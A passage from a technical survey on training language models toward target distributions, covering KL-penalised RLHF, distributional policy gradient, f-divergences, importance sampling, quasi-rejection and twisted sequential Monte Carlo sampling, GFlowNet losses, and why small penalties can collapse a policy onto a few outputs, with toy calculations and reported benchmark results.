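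Korbak, Perez and Buckley list as unexplained that, in one large RLHF project, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the base model. The route may also help explain this pattern. If the base model's rewards have variance v, a small tilt s raises the average reward by s·v and the KL by s²·v/2, so the gain in reward is √(2v·KL). This holds exactly for a tilt of any size if the rewards follow a normal distribution. Real training, however, may not follow the ideal route.

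Tan and Hong also show that, along this route and with a yes-or-no reward, the forward KL from the target depends only on the pass rates of the target and the policy. A policy that is harmless 73.1% of the time has a forward KL of 0.067 from a target that is harmless 88.1% of the time. Off the route, a policy can have a high pass rate and still be far from the target. One that always gives response 1 is perfectly harmless, but its forward KL from the target is infinite.

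Another of their theorems concerns a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. If the reward for a revision equals the improvement in quality, and the base model's data contain each revision as often as its reverse, repeated revision never moves the distribution of answers further from a fixed final distribution. That final distribution favours both good answers and common ones. The symmetry assumption is hard to accept for text in which people correct mistakes, because corrections usually come after errors.

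### Fixed and moving targets

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, place the main stages of language-model training in one framework.

| Training method | Target | Divergence | Target during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Training text | Forward KL | Fixed |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses | Forward KL | Fixed |
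| Distillation on a teacher's responses | Teacher model | Forward KL | Fixed |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher model | Reverse KL | Fixed |
| Reinforcement learning, yes-or-no reward | Policy's own passing responses | Forward KL, approximately | Moves |
| MaxRL | Policy's own passing responses | Forward KL | Moves |

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In the on-policy version, the student writes the responses and the teacher's probabilities correct them. The reinforcement learning in the table has no KL penalty. When RLHF has a KL penalty and its base model and reward don't change, it has a fixed target, the tilted distribution.

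For the last two rows, the target is the current policy conditioned on passing. If the policy passes with probability ρ, its forward KL from this target is −ln ρ, by the same calculation that gave −ln A for the base model. MaxRL maximises ln ρ, while ordinary reinforcement learning maximises ρ, which is close to ln ρ + 1 when ρ is near 1. For a single prompt, both move the policy in the same direction, but MaxRL gives more weight to prompts the policy rarely passes.

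Methods that share a fixed target can still produce different results. When Huang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on three closely related teachers, on-policy distillation scored 0.6 to 1.0 points higher than ordinary distillation with each teacher, averaged over three mathematics tests. With a much stronger teacher and a different student, ordinary distillation raised the average from 15.3 to 47.5, while on-policy distillation lowered it to 3.2. They argue that a student distant from its teacher writes responses to which the teacher assigns very low probability, and that the resulting large log-ratios make the training signal noisy.

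A moving target creates a further problem. An ideal update multiplies the probabilities of all passing responses by the same factor, so their relative probabilities and the target stay the same. But real training estimates each update from a small sample. Suppose a batch in the toy case contains responses 1 and 2 but not response 3. Training raises the probabilities of responses 1 and 2. The next target is computed from the updated policy, so it gives response 3 a lower probability, and nothing in the objective reverses the change.

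Such errors don't cancel out over time, even when they average zero. If a model gives two answers equally often, and noise is equally likely to move the split to 60–40 or 40–60, the average split stays 50–50. But entropy, a measure of variety, falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls in this way when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples, assuming that entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along each update. This assumption may not hold for a neural network.

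One experiment tested the prediction by penalising a small model for every response it wrote. Entropy fell overall, as the theory predicts, even though penalising mostly common responses might be expected to increase variety. Most steps did raise entropy, but rare large drops outweighed these increases. Techniques that reduce sampling noise, such as comparing each reward with an average, slowed the decline in entropy during reinforcement learning.

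Falling entropy alone does not prove that a policy has lost good responses. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, failing responses were several times more varied than passing ones by this measure, so total entropy falls simply because failures become rarer. What matters is variety among the passing responses. They therefore propose a conditional KL penalty:

KL(π⁺‖a⁺)

where the plus sign means "conditioned on passing". A policy can raise its pass rate at no cost, provided it keeps the base model's proportions among passing responses. In the toy case, every tilted distribution has a conditional KL of zero, while always giving response 1 costs 1.61. To estimate the gradient, training computes ln(π/a) for each passing response in a batch and subtracts the average over those responses. A batch with fewer than two passing responses provides no signal.

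Huang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data. A conditional penalty of weight 1 and an ordinary penalty of weight 0.3 kept correct solutions similarly varied, but the conditional penalty gave consistently higher accuracy. Training with no penalty did better on problems like those in the training set but collapsed on a much harder set. The comparison used one small model and one random seed.

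The conditional penalty does not restrict failing responses. That is reasonable in mathematics, where wrong answers are about equally bad. With a harmlessness test, however, the remaining failures could shift from mild harms to severe ones without being penalized.

### How developers compute the penalty

The exact KL between two language models is a sum over all possible responses, so developers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common formulas. For each token, let u be the base model's probability divided by the policy's. K1 is −ln u, and K3 is u − 1 − ln u. Both give the correct KL on average, but K3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

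Training, though, needs the gradient of the KL to update the parameters. Changing the parameters alters the KL by changing both the estimate for each response and how often the policy produces that response. Adding the estimate to the training loss accounts only for the change in the estimate, while subtracting it from the reward accounts only for the change in frequency. With K1, the change in the estimate averages zero, so putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average.

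| Estimator and position | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

These results come from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that Shah and colleagues trained on mathematics. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning models, uses K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward gave better final models. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% and 4%. Large-scale systems often train on responses from outdated copies of the policy for speed. None of the four versions gave a correct gradient in that setting, but the two stable ones still prevented the instability that appeared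 without any penalty.

Shah and colleagues show that K3 in the loss in effect penalises the forward KL at each token instead of the reverse KL of the whole response. This changes the target. If every response is a single token, the penalty becomes KL(a‖π). A formula that Huang and colleagues derive for forward-KL penalties then gives the best policy as β·a(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The harmless shares in the toy case are:

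| Penalty | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward KL | 70.7% | 80.9% | 91.0% |

At β = 0.2, harmful responses make up 9.0% of the target distribution under the forward KL penalty, compared with 0.7% under the reverse KL penalty. Forward KL heavily penalises a policy for making any of the base model's responses very rare, including harmful ones. As β shrinks, the harmful share therefore falls only roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, whereas it falls exponentially in 1/β under the reverse penalty.

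## How can a model be trained towards a target that cannot be sampled?

Reverse KL is convenient for training because it averages over the policy's own responses, which cost little to produce. Forward KL averages over the target's responses. Its gradient, the direction in which a change of parameters raises it fastest, is

∇KL(p‖π) = −Σ p(y)·∇ln π(y)

To reduce the forward KL, training should sample responses from the target and make each more likely under the model being trained. But the target is an energy-based model, which can only score responses, not generate them.

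If the target keeps only responses that pass a filter, and the base model's responses often pass, developers can train on the ones that do. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* calls this distillation. For more general scores, distillation requires knowing a limit on how far the score can exceed the base model's probability, and that limit is often unknown.

### Distributional policy gradient

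Importance sampling avoids the need for target samples. Training draws responses from a proposal q, a distribution that can write text, and weights each by how much more often the target would give it:

Σ p(y)·∇ln π(y) = (1/Z) · E_q[ (P(y)/q(y)) · ∇ln π(y) ]

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* turns this identity into an algorithm, distributional policy gradient (DPG):

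1. Set both the policy π and the proposal q to the base model.
2. Draw a response y from q and compute its weight, P(y)/q(y).
3. Change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises ln π(y), with a step proportional to the weight.
4. After a number of updates, check whether π is now better than q. If it is, use π as the new proposal.

Z is unknown, but it is the same for every response, so leaving it out only rescales the steps. An earlier version drew every response from the current policy and had trouble converging, probably because the sampling distribution kept changing. Step 4 keeps the proposal fixed until a better one exists. The original algorithm compares models by how well they predict held-out text, while Khalifa and colleagues compare estimates of the forward KL from the target.

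The first tests of DPG used binary strings, which are a far easier case than text. Each string had 30 digits and had to contain a particular pattern. Distillation was feasible in this setting, so DPG could be compared with it, and DPG's cross-entropy on test strings was at most 2% higher on average. When only 500 training strings were available, the DPG policy produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the initial model.

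### The baseline and Z

In the five-response toy case, suppose the target is the filtered model and the policy still equals the base model. If training samples from the policy, the weight P(y)/π(y) is 1 for each harmless response and 0 for each harmful one. Sampling a harmful response therefore changes nothing, and harmful responses lose probability only because harmless ones gain it. The updates are also noisy. If a batch contains too many copies of response 1, that response gains probability at the expense of responses 2 and 3.

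Korbak and colleagues reduce this noise with a baseline, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that subtracts a constant from every weight. The subtraction doesn't change the average update, because ∇ln π(y) averages zero over the policy's responses. They subtract the average weight, which turns out to be the partition function:

E_π[ P(y)/π(y) ] = Σ P(y) = Z

In the toy case Z is 0.5, so harmless draws now have a weight of +0.5 and harmful ones −0.5. For the leaky policy, which is harmful 7% of the time, the weights are +0.04 for harmless draws and −0.5 for harmful ones. Once the policy matches the target, every weight is zero. Without the baseline, every draw would still change the parameters, and the changes would cancel only on average.

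The same identity lets us estimate Z as the average weight of the sampled responses. Z stays constant while the policy changes, so the estimate can pool samples from all stages of training. Go and colleagues confirmed in one experiment that such estimates converged to the true value.

The table compares DPG with the ordinary policy gradient, which maximises an average reward R(y).

| | Policy gradient | DPG |
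|---|---|---|
| Weight on ∇ln π(y) | R(y) | P(y)/π(y) |
| Baseline | Average reward | Z |
| Baseline during training | Changes with the policy | Constant |
| Best possible policy | Gives only top-reward responses | Gives each response in proportion to P(y) |

The important difference is that DPG's weight is divided by π(y). A policy that always gives response 1 keeps earning the full reward under the ordinary policy gradient. Under DPG, the response's weight is 0.10/1, or −0.4 after subtracting Z, so training makes the response less likely.

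The weight P(y)/π(y) resembles a reward, but DPG doesn't maximise its average, because that average is Z for every policy that can produce all the target's responses. Korbak and colleagues point out that DPG omits the part of the average's gradient that comes from the weight itself changing as the policy changes. For the KL penalty in RLHF, the corresponding part averages to zero.

Korbak and colleagues tested six yes-or-no constraints on GPT-2 small. Like Khalifa and colleagues, they found that reinforcement learning lost variety with or without a KL penalty. DPG stayed closer to the base model, and the baseline made its training smoother. The baseline had the largest effect with small batches. When every text had to contain "amazing", a policy trained with the baseline on batches of 256 used the word in half its texts after a million samples. Without the baseline, training at that batch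 size never reached half.

### One gradient for many divergences

DPG reduces the forward KL. Go and colleagues generalise it to f-DPG, which can use any f-divergence:

D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(y) · f( π(y)/p(y) )

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = −ln t gives the forward KL, and f(t) = t·ln t gives the reverse KL. Differentiating each term, and using ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇ln π(y), leads to their main theorem:

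∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[ f′( π(y)/p(y) ) · ∇ln π(y) ]

The theorem also covers responses that the target gives zero probability, as long as training doesn't change which responses the policy can produce. Ordinary language models meet this condition because they give every text nonzero probability.

Training therefore works like a policy gradient with the pseudo-reward −f′(π(y)/p(y)). The table shows its value for three kinds of response. The constants in the two KL rows are set so that the pseudo-reward is zero when π(y) = p(y).

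| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Target excludes it | Policy gives it 100 times too often | Policy gives it 100 times too rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | −1 | −0.99 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | ln(p/π) | −∞ | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| Total variation | 0.5 or −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ln(1 + p/π) − ln 2 | −0.69 | −0.68 | 3.9 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. Both require an estimate of Z to compute p/π. For reverse KL, however, an error in Z only adds a constant, which the baseline removes.

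The choice of divergence also affects how noisy training is. Under forward KL, a single response that the policy gives far too rarely can outweigh the rest of its batch.

### When importance weights fail

Bach (2026), in *Exploding variance of means of exponentials*, gives a formula for this noise. Suppose the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with variance σ². The average of n weights then has a relative squared error of

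(exp(σ²) − 1) / n

Under the same assumption, the forward and reverse KL between policy and target both equal σ²/2. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows exponentially with the KL. The log-weight of a response is a sum over its tokens, so σ² tends to grow with length. The next table assumes that each token independently adds 0.05 to σ².

| Tokens | σ² | KL from target | Samples for a 10% error in Z |
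|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 172 |
| 80 | 4 | 2 | 5,360 |
| 180 | 9 | 4.5 | 810,000 |
| 500 | 25 | 12.5 | 7.2 trillion |

Estimating ln Z instead of Z doesn't help. Bach notes that, for large n, the variance of the logarithm grows in much the same way.

A small sample may also fail to reveal the problem. In the last row, half of the target's probability belongs to responses that the policy generates roughly once in 3.5 million attempts. A thousand samples will almost certainly include none of these responses, and the weights of those they do include may look normal.

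The toy case shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a policy gives response 1 99.6% of the time and each of the others 0.1% of the time. Response 1 has a weight of about 0.10, while responses 2 and 3 have weights of 220 and 180. In about 82% of batches of 100, neither response 2 nor response 3 appears, and the estimate of Z is about 0.10 instead of the true value of 0.50. If response 2 appears once, the estimate is about 2.3. The estimates average to the correct value over many batches, but hardly any single estimate is close to it.

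Developers can also use the weights that train the policy in DPG to estimate how far the policy is from the target. But this estimate is least reliable when the policy no longer covers part of the target, which is when developers most need it.

### Quasi-rejection sampling

A trained policy that falls short of its target can still be used as the proposal q in ordinary rejection sampling. This method draws a response y from q and accepts it with probability P(y)/(M·q(y)), where M is at least the highest ratio P(y)/q(y). Accepted responses follow the target exactly. With the leaky policy as the proposal, the highest ratio is 0.54, and rejection sampling reproduces the filtered model while accepting 93% of draws, compared with only 50% when the base model is the proposal.

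For text, the highest ratio is usually unknown and may not exist. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* proposes quasi-rejection sampling, which lets the developer choose any M and accepts with certainty whenever the ratio exceeds it. The output distribution is then proportional to

min( P(y), M·q(y) )

Responses with ratios below M keep their correct relative probabilities, and those with ratios above M appear too rarely. The output's total variation distance from the target is at most the probability that a response drawn from the target has a ratio above M. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses approximate rejection sampling using a related quantity, the share of the target's probability lost by capping the weights. Raising M brings the output closer to the target but lowers the acceptance rate.

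The method was tested on the earlier task of writing scientists' biographies, half of them about women. Its proposal distribution was the policy that Khalifa and colleagues had trained with DPG.

| Sampler | About scientists | About women |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| DPG policy | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| Accepting 1 draw in 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| Accepting 1 draw in 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |

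When the sampler accepts one response in ten, both percentages are close to their desired values, but the estimated total variation distance is still 0.27, meaning that more than a quarter of the probability would have to move to different responses to match the target. Matching the desired averages therefore doesn't show that a sampler has matched the target.

Developers can estimate this distance and the acceptance rate before choosing M, by importance sampling from the proposal. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* used a million samples for each set of estimates. These estimates have the weakness described above. If the proposal almost never generates some part of the target, its samples won't show what is missing.

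An older alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts with a text, proposes random changes and uses the score to decide whether to keep each one. Dai and Du note that some versions, such as Gibbs sampling, work with discrete data like text. Others need the gradient of the energy with respect to the input and so require continuous data. In the quasi-rejection experiments, methods that made local edits gave much worse text at similar efficiency. These methods also don't estimate how far their output is from the target.

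### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling evaluates only finished responses, so it wastes compute completing texts that went wrong early. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) instead evaluate partial texts with a twist function ψ, which they train to estimate how well a text is likely to score once the base model has finished it.

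The sampler writes K texts in parallel. After adding a token to each, it computes a weight:

(base model's probability of the token / proposal's probability of it) × (new ψ / old ψ)

It then draws K texts from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. This tends to duplicate promising texts and drop unpromising ones. The last step uses the true score instead of ψ.

In the toy case, responses 1 and 4 begin with "Sure" and the others with "Well". Of 1,000 partial texts from the base model, about 350 begin with "Sure". An ideal twist function gives each partial text a value equal to the chance that the base model finishes it harmlessly, which is 0.286 for the "Sure" texts and 0.615 for the "Well" texts. Resampling by these values leaves about 200 texts that begin with "Sure", matching their 20% share under the filtered target.

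Multiplying the average weights from all steps gives an estimate of Z. The estimate is correct on average even if ψ is poor, but a poor ψ makes it noisy. Its logarithm is too low on average, which gives a lower bound on ln Z. Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound by placing one exact sample from the target among the K texts and keeping it through every resampling step.

The simplest version uses a single text and no resampling. In the toy case, suppose the target is the tilted distribution at β = 0.5 and the proposal is the base model. The log-weight is 2 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one. Its average is 1.00 over the base model's responses and 1.76 over the target's, and the true ln Z, 1.43, lies between them. The gap between the two averages, 0.76, equals the forward KL plus the reverse KL. With more texts and resampling, the gap is still an upper bound on the sum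 of the two divergences between the sampler's output and the target. This check can detect a sampler that misses part of the target, which an estimate based only on the sampler's own texts cannot do.

The difficulty is obtaining the exact sample. For a filter, rejection sampling can produce one if texts that pass are not too rare. A simpler method works for infilling, where a model writes the text before a given ending. The base model writes 25 tokens, and the last ten are used as the given ending. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the target for that ending.

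Zhao and colleagues used their bounds to measure how close several methods came to their targets, using a 33-million-parameter story model and GPT-2 medium. One task was to produce toxic stories, because finding rare harmful outputs can help developers train against them. Each cell gives the reverse KL, then the forward KL.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
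| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| Twisted proposal | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |

PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, is used here to reduce the reverse KL. The twisted proposal samples each token with probability proportional to the base model's probability times ψ, without resampling. DPG did best on infilling, where it could train on exact target samples.

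In a stricter toxicity task, a story counted only if a classifier gave it a more than 99% chance of being toxic. Simple sampling from the base model generally found no such stories. Twisted proposals produced nearly exact target samples with a far smaller K than resampling texts drawn from the base model. This method requires training an additional function, and generating K texts in parallel whenever the sampler uses resampling.

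### Learning Z during training

Another approach makes Z a quantity to be learned. If the policy matches the target, ln π(y) = ln P(y) − ln Z for every response. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are models trained to produce objects in proportion to a score. One of their training losses, called trajectory balance, penalises violations of that equation:

( ln Z_φ + ln π(y) − ln P(y) )²

where Z_φ is the learned estimate. This loss can use responses from any source that can produce every text, without importance weights, because the equation has to hold for all of them. It does require every score to be above zero, so, as with reverse KL, a filter has to be replaced by a softer target.

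In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) use a variant that compares scores for the same text stopped at different points. Z cancels out of these comparisons, so it does not have to be learned. They train on responses from the current policy, from a version of it with altered randomness and from a store of past responses.

In one demonstration, a 6-billion-parameter model was asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, and it strongly favoured some numbers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded all valid integers equally taught it to give valid answers but left these preferences in place. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. The divergence was easy to measure directly by counting answers, because so few were possible.

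In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) apply trajectory balance to reasoning models, using a small network to predict ln Z from the prompt. They prove that when responses come from the current policy, the loss has the same average gradient as the reverse KL, up to a constant factor. An error in the predicted ln Z then acts like a different baseline and doesn't bias the policy's update.

Responses of up to 8,000 tokens made the gradients unstable, so Zhu and colleagues divide ln π(y) and ln a(y) by the response's length, |y|. This changes the target. Setting the new loss to zero gives

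π(y) = a(y) · exp( |y| · (s(y) − ln Z_φ) )

where s(y) is the scaled reward. If s(y) − ln Z_φ is 0.001, a 1,000-token response becomes 2.7 times as likely as under the base model, and a 2,000-token response with the same reward becomes 7.4 times as likely. They also standardise each reward against the other responses in its group of eight. A correct answer therefore scores seven times as high when it is the only one in its group as when seven of the eight are correct. The target that FlowRL actually pursues thus depends on length and on the current batch, unlike the fixed tilted distribution from which its derivation starts.

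Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report that the method outperformed GRPO by an average of 10.0% and PPO by 5.1% across six mathematics benchmarks, and that it produced more varied solutions. These results measure how useful the method is, but not how close the trained model is to the target.

The learned Z also can't show whether the policy has reached the target. When a policy trains only on its own responses, the trajectory-balance loss is minimised at ln Z_φ = ln Z − KL(π‖p). Dai and Du describe this quantity as a lower bound obtained from the same optimisation that trains the sampler. It is close to ln Z only if the policy is already close to the target. In the toy case with β = 0.5, a policy that always gives response 1 can reach a loss of zero by learning Z_φ = 0.74, although the true value is 4.19. Training on responses from other sources would expose the error.

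All these losses need the probability of a complete response. An ordinary language model can compute it, but a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes, can't easily. *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Shankar, 2026) derives an upper bound on an energy-matching loss that developers can use for these models. The method avoids the variance of importance weights, and it matched or outperformed comparable reinforcement-learning methods.

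### Sampling the target without training

*ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the base model unchanged and tries to sample from the tilted distribution during generation. At several points in a response, the base model writes candidate continuations and completes each one several times. The method averages exp(r/β) over each candidate's completions, which estimates the value an ideal twist function would give that candidate. It then picks one candidate with probability proportional to its average and continues from there.

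Li and colleagues prove that the output approaches the target as the numbers of candidates and completions grow. Their bound on the total variation distance between the two shrinks only with the square roots of these numbers, and it increases with the number of selection points. They recommend three completions per candidate. With a yes-or-no reward, three completions can only give an estimated pass rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A candidate whose completions fail 1% of the time would get an estimate of 1 in 97% of cases.

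On four benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, ETS raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 60.6% to 69.3%, while GRPO training raised it to 66.0%. ETS took about seven times as long as ordinary generation. A faster version used a smaller model for the completions and corrected for the difference with importance weights. It took about five times as long and scored 66.5%.

ETS requires extra computation for every response, whereas the computation for training is mostly done once. However, a developer using ETS can change the reward without retraining. The result is harder to check than a trained policy because the probability of a response cannot be read directly from the model. It depends on all the candidates and completions that might have been drawn along the way.

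The reward in these experiments was also a substitute, because correct answers aren't available when a model is in use. Li and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to completions that agreed with the majority answer and 0 to the rest, so even an exact sampler would favour the answer the base model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

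## Does the choice of divergence change what the model learns?

The divergences in the last section are all minimized when the policy equals the target, so in principle the choice between them matters only under misspecification, when the policy cannot match the target exactly. Each divergence then ranks the possible approximations differently.

Dymetman compares two policies in the five-response toy case. The leaky policy keeps the filtered model's proportions and is harmless 93% of the time. The other, which could be called lopsided, gives the three harmless responses probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.88 and each harmful response 0.01. It is harmless 98% of the time but nearly always gives response 3.

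| Divergence from the filtered model | Leaky | Lopsided | What raises it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.07 | 0.91 | Responses the policy gives far too rarely |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.76 | Large mismatches in either direction |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.02 | 0.18 | Mismatches in either direction, up to a ceiling of ln 2 |
| Total variation | 0.07 | 0.54 | The amount of misplaced probability, whatever the ratios |
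| α-divergence, α = 0.99 | 7.00 | 2.63 | Probability on responses the target excludes |
| Reverse KL | infinite | infinite | Probability on responses the target excludes |

The α-divergences form a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1:

D_α(π‖p) = ( 1 − Σ π(y)^α · p(y)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) )

In the toy case, the lopsided policy becomes the closer of the two once α passes about 0.92. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove a formula that explains the switch. If a share m of the policy's responses passes the filter, and π⁺ is the policy conditioned on passing, then

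D_α(π‖p*) = (1 − m^α) / (α(1 − α)) + m^α · D_α(π⁺‖p*)

The first term measures leakage, and the second measures how much the policy distorts the proportions among passing responses. For the lopsided policy, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.89 at α = 0, and 2.00 and 0.63 at α = 0.99. As α approaches 1, the leakage term grows without limit while the other stays finite, so the policy with the higher pass rate eventually has the lower divergence, however much it distorts the proportions.

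The same asymmetry appears in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), which moves 5% of a bell-shaped distribution to a new peak far from the rest. In one setting, this raises the forward KL from the original distribution by 0.05 and the reverse KL by 0.70. *MaD-RL* (2026) has to give the excluded categories a small probability before it can use reverse KL with a sharply peaked target.

### Thirteen tasks on small models

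In 2023, Go and colleagues tested whether these differences matter in practice. They used f-DPG to train policies on thirteen tasks, with forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon as objectives. Most policies started from GPT-2 small. During training, they estimated each policy's distance from the target by all four measures, regardless of which one they were minimising.

One task was to write positive text. The target was a(y)·φ(y)¹⁰, where φ is a classifier's probability that the text is positive, so a text rated 90% positive is upweighted 357 times as much as one rated 50%. Minimising reverse KL gave by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest sentiment scores, but it did not reduce the other three divergences, and the texts became much less varied. The other three objectives reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

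For most targets, one or a few objectives did best by every measure, including those the other objectives directly minimize. When texts had to contain a given word, such as "amusing", training on forward KL ended with a higher forward KL than training on any of the alternatives. Go and colleagues attribute this to the noisy weights of forward KL, but larger batches reduced the noise without closing the gap. The pseudo-reward for total variation doesn't shrink as the policy nears the target, and this objective converged poorly on the religious-regard task, where the base model started close to the target.

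Across the tasks, reverse KL tended to give high compliance and low variety, forward KL tended to do the opposite, and Jensen–Shannon fell in between. On the sentiment task, the order of the four objectives stayed broadly the same for models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all of which are very small by current standards.

Another experiment removed misspecification by choosing a target that the policy's architecture could represent. Forward KL still lagged. Under reverse KL, variety fell sharply at first, then recovered as the policy covered the rest of the target. So some of the differences between objectives come from how easily each can be trained, and would remain even if the policy could represent every target.

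### Why a smaller β can narrow the policy

Dymetman's 2026 argument concerns the reverse KL, which reinforcement learning minimises. The reverse KL from any ordinary language model to the filtered model is infinite, so training aims at the tilted distribution instead. Repeatedly lowering β seems a natural way to make that target as clean as required.

With a yes-or-no reward, the objective J is the pass rate minus β times the KL from the base model. The lopsided policy's pass rate is 0.05 higher than the leaky policy's, and its KL is 0.78 higher (1.22 against 0.44). The difference in J is therefore 0.05 − 0.78β, so the lopsided policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

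| β | Leaky | Lopsided | Response 2 only | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

At β = 0.064, the tilted target gives a harmful response about once in six million attempts, so it is almost identical to the filtered model. The leaky policy is much closer to that target in total variation, but the lopsided policy scores higher on the objective. A policy that always gives response 2 overtakes the leaky policy at nearly the same β.

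The filtered model would beat all of them at small β if the policy could reach it. Dymetman argues that it usually can't, whereas a narrow policy is easy to learn. A model can repeat one accepted text just by making the right token likely at each step, but to reproduce the filtered model it has to adjust its probabilities wherever texts branch, according to how likely all the continuations are to be accepted. As β falls, training therefore drives the policy towards a few outputs that are reliably accepted. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

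### A model with 27 possible texts

To check the prediction, Dymetman built a model small enough to compute exactly. Texts consist of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a text passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 texts pass, and the base model produces a passing text about 35% of the time. The policy chooses its last token based only on the middle one. It has no access to the first token at that point, so it can't reproduce the filtered model.

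| β | Entropy | Most probable texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 texts |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0. At small β, the trained policy's total variation distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although another policy in the same family has a distance of about 0.37. Eight random base models gave the same pattern. The policy with the lowest forward KL kept far more variety, but 39% of its texts passed the test, hardly more than the base model's 35%.

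Misspecification explains only part of this collapse. In a policy of this kind that always passes, the middle token determines the last one, which must equal the first, so the policy can write at most one text per middle token. This limits it to three of the nine passing texts. The further drop to one text happened because training failed to find a better policy. A policy that writes 000, 010 and 020 in the base model's proportions also passes every time and stays closer to the base model than one that writes only 000, so it has a higher J at every β.

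A remark in the same paper supports this reading. Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, so that it could match the filtered model, but training at small β still collapsed. The early pressure to pass the test pushed the policy towards a single text before it could approach the target. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

### α-DPG and formal proofs

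Kruszewski and colleagues tested the α-family on a larger model. Their method, α-DPG, is f-DPG with an α-divergence to the filtered model. Each response has the pseudo-reward

( p*(y)/π(y) )^(1−α) − 1

which is −1 for an incorrect response at every α. A correct response that the policy gives 100 times too rarely earns 99 at α = 0, 9 at α = 0.5, 0.58 at α = 0.9 and 0.005 at α = 0.999. Near α = 1, all correct responses earn almost the same, as they do in plain reinforcement learning. Because training was unstable at low α, Kruszewski and colleagues cap the pseudo-reward at 10, so their version of α = 0 only approximates forward KL.

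The task was to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts does.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
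| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Training directly for pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% |
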